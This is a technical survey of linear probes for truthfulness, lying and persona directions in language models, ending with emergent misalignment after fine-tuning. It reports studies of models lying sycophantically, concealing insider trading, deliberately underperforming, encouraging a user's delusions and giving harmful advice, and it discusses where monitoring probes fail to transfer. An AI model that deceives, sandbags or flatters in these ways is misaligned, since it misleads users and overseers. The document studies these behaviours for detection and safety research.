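The logic subspace still worked when Kean and Boix-Adsera reworded an argument, but it transferred only partly to a separate benchmark. Researchers have tested transfer much more thoroughly for truthfulness, by training a probe on one kind of true and false statement and scoring it on many others. Some probes transfer almost perfectly, some do no better than chance, and some rank false statements above true ones. Successful transfer doesn't show that the model uses the direction, and a failure is only weak evidence against a shared direction.

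### From city names to Spanish words

The idea of a transferable truth direction comes mainly from *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark (2023). They recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the full stop of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Within each set of similarly worded statements, the first two principal components of the centred activations separated true from false. In the 13B model, PC1 of the city statements also separated true from false in other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

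Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark later found that, in some layers, the direction separating true from false statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction separating true from false negations. They suggest that models also represent how closely two things are associated. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both mention two closely associated places, but only the first is true. In affirmative statements, association and truth go together, so a probe trained only on those may learn association instead of truth and misclassify negations.

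Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Vicidomini then ran uncentred PCA on the differences between matched true and false statements, mixing affirmative and negated pairs. PC1 had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity direction, along which truth reverses under negation, and only 0.157 with the general truth direction, which works for both kinds of statement.

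This follows from how PCA treats two kinds of shift. Let g be the part of the true-minus-false shift that both kinds of statement share, and p the part that changes sign, so that affirmative pairs shift by g + p and negated pairs by g − p. If the two shifts are equally long, g and p are perpendicular and the cosine between the shifts is

(|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²).

Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415, so p accounts for about 71% of the squared length and PC1 points along p. Centring would make this worse, because with equal numbers of each kind it removes g completely. The plain average of the differences is exactly g. A researcher who kept only PC1 here would discard most of the direction that transfers.

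Even without negation, a single component misses some of the information that a full linear probe captures, and the amount varies by model. On affirmative statements from the CounterFact dataset, PC1 of the matched differences had an AUROC of 0.616 to 0.876 across 14 models, and a full linear probe scored 0.007 to 0.150 higher. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, mixing in questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, lowered PC1's score from 0.792 to 0.638 but hardly affected the full probe. Vicidomini attributes the drop to the difficulty of fitting one axis to varied material. However, PC1 scored only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone, so the mixing may not be the main cause.

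### The same probe at different layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds.

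At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had studied layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues think this subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. High accuracy on the training task did not reveal the reversal, so a researcher who picked the earliest accurate layer would have found a direction that fails after a simple change of wording.

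At layer 25, a probe could transfer to very different kinds of statements. One trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city statements, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". But a probe trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so truth was readable there, but along a different direction.

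The prompt also affects transfer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Transfer from two-step arithmetic to city statements, which had been weak, rose to 0.96. A transfer score therefore describes a probe at one layer with one prompt, and it may be very different for another layer or prompt in the same model.

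### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The widest test so far is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
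- **Ethical:** judgements of whether a described action is wrong.

Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the honest comparison cases, the expert favoured the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, they count true ones as lies. The remaining three datasets come from earlier work in which models lied while playing a role, concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed.

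They trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 activations, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. Testing the probes across datasets gives a transfer matrix with one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset. Its main features are below.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | New examples from the same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
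| Any of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | about as good as the best single-dataset probe |

A direction learned on one of the five kinds of truth generally works well on the others, even though subjects such as arithmetic, Frodo and perjury have little in common. Transfer to the three earlier lying datasets is mixed.

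The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset reverse the literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that tracked compliance with the user's expectations would score 1. The truth probes scored about 0.55. Relabelling the statements by literal truth would change this to about 0.45, which is still close to chance, so the reversed labels don't explain the failure. The instruction to act dishonestly seems to have changed the activations enough that the probes no longer track either property well.

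For sycophancy, some of the separation may come from the training that turns base models into chat models. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test for a causal link. In the Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only when they regularised the probes more strongly.

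True and false statements overlapped along the leading principal components of these activations, and Ying and colleagues conclude that the model encodes truth in directions with less variance. Marks and Tegmark could separate true from false statements in their first two components because their statements varied in little besides truth. Whether PC1 reflects truth thus depends heavily on what else varies in the data.

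### Does joint training find a shared direction?

Ying and colleagues argue that the poor transfer to lying does not rule out a general truth direction, because the probe trained on all the datasets works on all of them. A probe trained on one dataset may combine a general direction with features that predict truth only in that dataset. If those features dominate, the probe fails on other datasets even though the general direction exists.

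That is logically correct, but successful joint training doesn't establish a shared direction either. Suppose true and false statements about cities have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and sycophantic answers have activations (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each dataset uses its own axis, so a probe trained on either is at chance on the other. Yet the direction (1, 1)/√2 classifies both perfectly. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, joint training could easily combine ten separate directions into one that works on all ten datasets.

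Ying and colleagues also removed one probe direction after another, as Jiang did for bracket depth, but they trained the probes on all the datasets together. The first five directions all worked well across datasets, and the first one's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these and others that several datasets shared, they still found directions that worked on one dataset and were near chance on the rest. They call this a spectrum from general to specific directions. The evidence for specific directions is convincing, but the general ones came from joint training, so each could still be a combination of separate directions.

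A better test trains the probe jointly on all the datasets but one and scores it on the one left out. In the example above, a combination of the city and sycophancy axes would be useless for a third dataset with its own axis. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test with probes that separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives average AUROC on three datasets, which cover science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims.

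| Model | TruthfulQA probe, on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe, on the other three | Joint probe, on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Training on several datasets made probes much better on a dataset they had never seen, at least in the larger models. In Mistral-7B, the clearest case, the TruthfulQA probe alone gave no sign of a shared correctness direction, but the joint probe scored 0.806. The three GPT-2 models, all small base models, gained little. The five models that gained more have at least a billion parameters and had instruction training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and instruction training.

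Transfer was worse on a fifth dataset, HaluEval. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. When Cho and colleagues trained a new probe on HaluEval itself, it reached an AUROC of 0.99, and its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the TruthfulQA direction. They conclude that HaluEval has a readable correctness signal, but in a different direction from the one learned on TruthfulQA.

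Models also differ in how much transfers without joint training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures a probe's advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. It reports that a Llama model's probes kept 81% of this advantage when moved between three datasets, with the average advantage falling from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. For Gemma and Qwen the figures were −54% and −14%, so the transferred probes did worse than the baseline. Qwen's probes had little advantage even before transfer, so their failure is less informative than Gemma's.

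### Comparing directions by what they do to the data

Two probes with perpendicular weights can still rank the same statements in nearly the same order, so a cosine of 0.08 doesn't show that two directions are unrelated. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Weights on those dimensions change a probe's direction with little effect on its scores.

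Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since aᵀΣb is the covariance of those scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes. Take two probes a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is

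(1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6,

so they appear to point in largely opposite directions. The covariance-weighted cosine is

(100 × 1 − 1 × 4) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 4) = 96/104 = 0.92.

The probes disagree only about the second axis, where there is almost nothing to disagree about, and so they give nearly the same ranking.

For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared the probe from the first dataset with a probe trained on the second, using a cosine similarity that accounts for the second dataset's covariance. A linear fit on this similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Many pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine near zero whether they transferred well or not.

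A follow-up paper explains why the fit is so close. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, assume that the classes are equally large and that a probe's scores within each class follow a normal distribution. Let s be the distance between the two classes' average scores, in units of the standard deviation within a class. Then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

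where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula holds when the best possible probe separates the classes very well. Both quantities rise with s and level off in a similar way:

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Plotting one column against the other gives almost a straight line. In eight combinations of model, layer and subject, including gender and general language tasks, R² was at least 0.93 for the weighted cosine and between 0.06 and 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. When the reference probe was a difference of means, R² fell to 0.79 on the truth data.

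By the same formulas, an AUROC of 0.18 on HaluEval corresponds to a weighted cosine of −0.54 or lower, if their assumptions hold there. The two correctness directions are nearly perpendicular by the ordinary cosine, but in the worst case their scores on HaluEval are substantially opposed. Some feature with considerable variance must have predicted correct answers in TruthfulQA and wrong ones in HaluEval.

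Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly, so it isn't a shortcut for predicting transfer. A high value shows only that two probes give similar scores on one of the datasets, not that the model processes both in the same way. The measure is mainly useful for keeping readers from wrongly concluding that representations are separate because their ordinary cosine is low.

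### How far wording alone can go

A probe might also transfer because both datasets contain the same superficial clues. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple classifier achieves from limited information, such as the words of a statement without any knowledge of the world. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

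(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Comparing a probe's score with its floor and ceiling can change how we interpret a drop in performance. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. When the studies became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered about the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling, 78% before the change and 82% after it. The data had become less informative, so the drop in R² is not evidence that the model's representation deteriorated.

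For truth, Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements. Within a single dataset, most scored near chance, but on comparisons between numbers they were 97% to 99% accurate. "Ninety-five is larger than ..." is usually true whatever follows, so high probe accuracy on those datasets is weak evidence that the model represents truth. Garg then tested the classifiers on other datasets, next to the published difference-of-means probes:

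| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Spanish words, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

These figures are accuracies, with chance at 0.50. In the first two rows, wording does not help predict whether a statement is true, and the probes are almost perfect. In the first row, the probes close (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the accuracy from wording alone and a ceiling of 1. This is strong evidence that the transferred direction reflects something the model computed.

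The last row shows why a text-only floor is also useful when transfer fails. Clues about the size of the numbers reverse completely between "larger than" and "smaller than", and the 13B model's probe reverses almost completely. The probe may just have learned the same clues. Garg does not compute a share of the gap when the floor is well below chance, because the formula no longer makes sense.

A classifier that uses only wording has no information about geography or Spanish, so beating it does not prove that a probe tracks truth. The probe could instead track the probability the model assigns to the statement. The second row is the best evidence against this. For negated statements about Spanish words, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.89 between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned. A probe that tracked probability would have done very badly on these statements,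 but theirs was 99% accurate.

The same check would be valuable for the transfer matrix from Ying and colleagues. They asked a language model to make false statements by negating true ones, partly by adding "not", and used the same instructions for several kinds of truth. A probe that learned to associate "not" with falsehood could transfer between those datasets and fail on sycophancy. This can't explain all the transfer results, because in the ethical dataset the reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and either can be true. The check would show how much it explains. It would also help interpret the AUROC of 0.99 on HaluEval, which would be less impressive if right and wrong answers differed in style or length.

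### The direction that detects best may not be the one that steers best

If the model used a general truth direction when answering questions, adding a multiple of it to the activations should make answers more or less truthful in many areas. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 8B with 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They measured how this steering changed the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

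Directions specific to one dataset increased the difference by 0.05 on average, making the model slightly better at preferring the truth. The general direction, which detected untruth most widely, reduced the difference by 0.07, making the model slightly worse at preferring the truth. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

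One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the model's answers. In the earlier example, a step of length 1 along (1, 1)/√2 moves a city statement by 0.71 along the axis that matters for it, and by the same amount along the sycophancy axis. If the combination had ten equal parts, the step would move the statement by 1/√10, or 0.32, along the relevant axis. The direction would still detect untruth in all ten datasets, but steering with it would have a weak effect and would also move the statement along the nine other axes.

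This explains a weaker effect but not a harmful one. The sycophancy direction might explain the harm, since it lowered performance even more than the general direction, which presumably contains some of it. The test also favours specific directions, because most of them came from datasets about facts and SimpleQA consists of factual questions. Steering against sycophancy might produce a different ranking. The effects are also small. A change of 0.05 in log-probability multiplies the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one by 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies it by 0.93. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering altered the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

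Marks and Tegmark found a much larger gap between detection and control. They added directions learned on several datasets to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted them from those for true ones, then measured how far the model's output shifted between "true" and "false". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones, or the reverse.

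| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

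In the 13B model, the two methods produced probes of very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but the difference of means had about five times the effect. The gap nearly disappeared in the 70B model. The direction in the last row came from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how likely the last token was. Probes trained on that text were poor at detecting truth in general, yet in the 13B model the direction moved false statements almost as far as the one learned from cities. Truth and probability are closely correlated for the Spanish statements, which may be why this direction worked.

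Steering can also have a clear effect within one dataset. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along its correctness direction on new TruthfulQA questions, its error rate varied by 9.1 percentage points, from about 52% to 61%. Steering along random directions changed it by 0.8 points. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the effect transfers to other datasets.

The cities direction in Marks and Tegmark's experiment is therefore the best evidence here that different statements share a pathway. Although learned from geography, it changed the model's verdicts about Spanish vocabulary, with scores of 0.77 and 0.90 in the 13B model. But every prompt asked for the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may control how the model judges a statement rather than how it answers ordinary questions. Adding the same direction while asking the model to translate the Spanish word would distinguish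 these possibilities.

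## Personas: a first component shared by three language models

The truth directions sometimes transferred between kinds of statement within one model. Research on personas, the characters a language model can play, adds a comparison between models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed the first principal component of hundreds of characters in each of three models and found that it orders the characters in nearly the same way each time. This component reflects how closely a model keeps to its usual manner as a helpful assistant, which is a trait rather than a skill such as reading. Because a trait can't be scored by correct answers, most of the evidence comes from steering with the component rather than removing it.

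### One average vector per character

Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 roles, using five differently worded instructions per role, and asked the same 240 questions each time, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A separate language model sorted the answers into fully in character, partly in character (the model still identified itself as an AI), and out of character. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all answer tokens in each of the first two groups that had at least ten answers, so a role could contribute up to two vectors. They then subtracted the overall mean and ran PCA.

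| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| One end of PC1 | bohemian, trickster, bard | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | ghost, hermit, wraith |
| Other end of PC1 | engineer, analyst, researcher | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

When the models played no role, their activations were close to the second end of PC1. On a scale where the two most extreme characters on each component are at 0 and 1, this default Assistant was 0.03 from that end, but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine components.

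Averaging over each role's answers removes most of the variation unrelated to the role before PCA begins. Suppose that the role contributes 1 unit of the variance between single answers, the question 5, and everything else, such as wording and length, 94. The role explains 1% of that variance. Every role is given the same questions, so over a full set of 1,200 answers the questions contribute the same amount to each average, and centring removes it. If the answers are otherwise independent, averaging reduces the 94 to 94/1,200, or 0.08, and the role explains 1/1.08, or 93%. With only ten answers per role, and different questions for each role, it would explain about 9%.

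The 4 to 19 components therefore describe how the averages differ. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model could count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call persona space "remarkably low-dimensional", but some of that low dimensionality comes from the averaging. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports a more complex structure, with an estimated 15 to 23 dimensions in each of three models and the personas lying on a curved surface.

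In 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects content and syntax. They don't specify whether these figures include all the components or just the leading ones, which matters because 463 random directions in Qwen's 5,120 dimensions would explain about 9% of the variance on average.

The sorting of answers may also have influenced PC1. With 275 roles and 377 to 463 vectors, at least 102 vectors in Llama and 188 in Qwen must come from answers in which the model still identified itself as an AI, so PCA was likely to find a contrast between the Assistant and other characters. Repeating PCA on only the fully in-character vectors would show how much this matters. A second analysis by Lu and colleagues gives PC1 some independent support. They ran PCA on 240 traits, using differences between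 answers prompted to show a trait and answers prompted to avoid it. PC1 again had Assistant-like traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" at one end, and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

### What agreement between models adds

The three models have unrelated axes, so a direction in one can't be compared directly with a direction in another. Lu and colleagues computed the cosine between PC1 and each role vector within each model, then correlated these cosines between models. The correlation exceeded 0.92 for every pair of models. For PC2 it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma, and PC3 agreed even less, so only the first component is clearly common to all three.

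Agreement of this kind should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, especially when there are few items. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) matched three personality factors across three models using 19 traits. On a similar measure, the match was at least 0.92, while the 95th percentile for random data was 0.58. Lu and colleagues compared hundreds of roles, so chance is very unlikely to explain their result.

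This comparison changes the network rather than the inputs, unlike tests of transfer between datasets, and it makes it unlikely that PC1 is a quirk of one model's training. It doesn't show that any of the models uses PC1 to choose a character. A ghost's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and style whichever model writes them, so networks that merely represent those differences might order the characters similarly. One could estimate this effect by ranking the roles using only the words in their answers and correlating that ranking with PC1, much as Garg did for truth probes.

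However, different models don't necessarily represent the same material in similar ways. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that five small models arrange 21 emotions in closely matching ways, but that these arrangements correlate at only 0.53 to 0.63 with those of another model, and at 0.18 to 0.25 with those of that model's base version.

Similar geometry also does not establish how similarly the models behave. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that the effects of personas on one model, after a single rescaling, explained a median of 47% of the corresponding differences in another model on new questions.

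### PC1 or the difference of means

Lu and colleagues also defined an Assistant Axis, which is the average for the default Assistant minus the average of the fully in-character role vectors. Its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 means PC1 accounts for about half of the axis's squared length, so the two directions are related but far from identical.

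Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles that they normally play while admitting to being an AI, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to claim to be the character. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering with PC1 had similar effects, although it led Qwen to invent human experiences more often and to sound mystical less often. Lu and colleagues don't report steering with random directions of the same size, but steering in a random direction seems unlikely to produce coherent life stories.

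PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the others in a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release in the same series as Llama 3.3. The default Assistant was also not near either end of PC1. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for new models, since it always contrasts the Assistant with the other roles.

Any two sets of activations have a difference of means, so finding one isn't evidence that the contrast is important to the model. PC1 is more informative when it lines up with the Assistant, because PCA could have found something else. In Llama 3.1, where PC1 doesn't line up, the model could still have such a direction spread over later components. *From Stories to Features* (2026) avoids this dependence on the order of components by comparing models on the cosines between all pairs of 1,036 concept vectors.

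The axis also varies by language within one model. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had 0.886. If the English and Swahili axes were the same apart from independent noise in each run, their cosine should be about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. Noise therefore explains little of the difference between them. Machine translation could explain some of it, since no native speaker checked the translations.

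These cosines aren't comparable with the 0.92 between models, which compares orderings of roles rather than directions. The Swahili axis might order the characters much as the English one does. But a developer who monitors a model along the English axis needs both the direction and a threshold, and the threshold transfers worse than the direction. In all 30 other languages, the default Assistant fell below a threshold that Yoo and colleagues took from English data.

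### The same component in base models

Lu and colleagues also ran answers generated by the trained version of Gemma through its base version, which has had no assistant training, and repeated the PCA. The two models share their axes, so their components can be compared directly. The base model's first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the trained version. Assistant training evidently did not create PC1. But the base model was processing the trained model's answers, so this result shows that it represents the differences between characters without establishing that it would produce them itself.

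Steering provides some evidence that it would. Lu and colleagues took the difference-of-means axis from the trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and had them continue openings such as "My job is to". The continuations described more supportive and professional occupations, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer religious purposes. The axis therefore seems to build on a type of person that the base models had already learned, with the idea of being an AI added later. PC1 had similar effects in Gemma but ambiguous ones in Llama 3.1, as expected given its failure there.

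### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues then used the axis to track activations during conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another language model played the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated this with three different models as the user. Activations stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations but moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in discussions about the nature of AI. PC1 showed largely the same pattern.

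The model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message, rather than on a gradual build-up as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its normal range.

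A low coordinate might also reflect a literary style more than a lost identity. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), features that distinguish assistant text from stories moved activations along a similar axis. Conversations about feelings or consciousness encourage literary writing, so comparing coordinates for answers matched in style would help separate style from identity.

In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who had come to believe they were uncovering machine sentience. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while capping the activations (raising the coordinate to a fixed minimum whenever it fell lower), the model answered more cautiously. In their broader tests, capping along PC1 instead was less effective at preventing harmful answers, even though steering along the two directions had similar effects.

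Models that stay stable over 15 turns of coding may still drift in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports changes in models' tone and self-descriptions during coding sessions of thousands of steps, with drift across 23 models from ten organisations. It measures behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the models also move along the axis.

### Persona components as inputs to a probe

A persona component that reflects a general disposition should help detect behaviour in data that was not used to find it. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this for deception and sycophancy in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, mainly with Llama 3.2 3B. They averaged activations for eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. For sycophancy, they used five flattering and five critical personas. PC1 separated each pair of groups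 cleanly. This is less surprising than the result for 275 varied roles, because Mahadik and Skapars chose the personas as opposites.

The more demanding test used five datasets of deceptive and honest answers and five of sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones. Without further training, PC1 and the difference of means between the persona groups were the most reliable directions for telling the answers apart. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on the coordinates along the first three components and compared them with probes trained on full activations.

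| Training and test data | Effect of using persona components |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | Some losses |
| Two deception datasets | Gains for most pairs, largest where transfer had been weak; losses for a few pairs that were already strong |
| Two sycophancy datasets in the same cluster | Little need for improvement, since full activations already transferred well |
| Two sycophancy datasets in different clusters | Most of the gains, since full activations transferred poorly |
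| Mixed deception and sycophancy data, with components from both sets of personas | Gains for many pairs, largest where transfer had been weak |

The losses within a dataset would make sense if three components leave out clues that work only in that dataset. The two sycophancy clusters are harder to interpret. They could be different kinds of sycophancy, but three of the five datasets come from one benchmark, so a shared format may also contribute to the clustering. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters correspond to distinct states of the model.

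The sycophancy test sets are also small, with 22 to 40 examples each. By chance alone, an AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 with 22 balanced examples and about 0.09 with 40. A consistent pattern over many pairs is therefore more convincing than a gain for any single pair.

Some of the improvement might come from using fewer inputs. A probe on full activations has 3,072 weights, and the smallest training set has 84 examples, so the probe can easily fit chance patterns in the data. Mahadik and Skapars included two controls for this: random subspaces and, as a stricter test, the principal components of the datasets themselves. But their written conclusions mostly compare persona components with full activations, and that comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the personas and how much from having fewer inputs.

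The choice of components matters too. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other datasets. Probes that used the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. These scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832 when labelled examples from the new dataset were used to choose about 15 of the first 100 components. The same number of components taken in order of variance did far worse on both. PC1 was useful for personas because averaging had already removed most of the unrelated variation, whereas these components came from individual answers.

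A language model selected 19 components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without access to the new data. With these components, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Yoo and Skapars did not change any activations, so these results concern only detection.

How well a probe works may also depend on the model's current persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the character the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that a probe for a model's task preferences transferred between prompted personas, though noisily. In a larger model, such a probe hardly transferred between the default Assistant and a persona created by fine-tuning. A monitor built on the Assistant's activations could therefore become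 less accurate when the model stops behaving like the Assistant.

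## Emergent misalignment: a direction that transfers between some fine-tuned models and not others

Fine-tuning, like prompting, can change a model's persona. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

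Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In one of their examples, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the assistant recommends cryptocurrencies instead. A direction from one advice-trained model suppresses misalignment in others, but directions from models trained on insecure code have not suppressed it in models trained on medical advice.

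### One direction, three models

Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to fixed weights. In one misaligned model, they found a direction at each layer by subtracting the mean activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. According to Nadaf's account of their results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), projecting out the layer-24 direction at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and projecting it out at layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Projecting out the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data. Directions computed separately for each model had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers.

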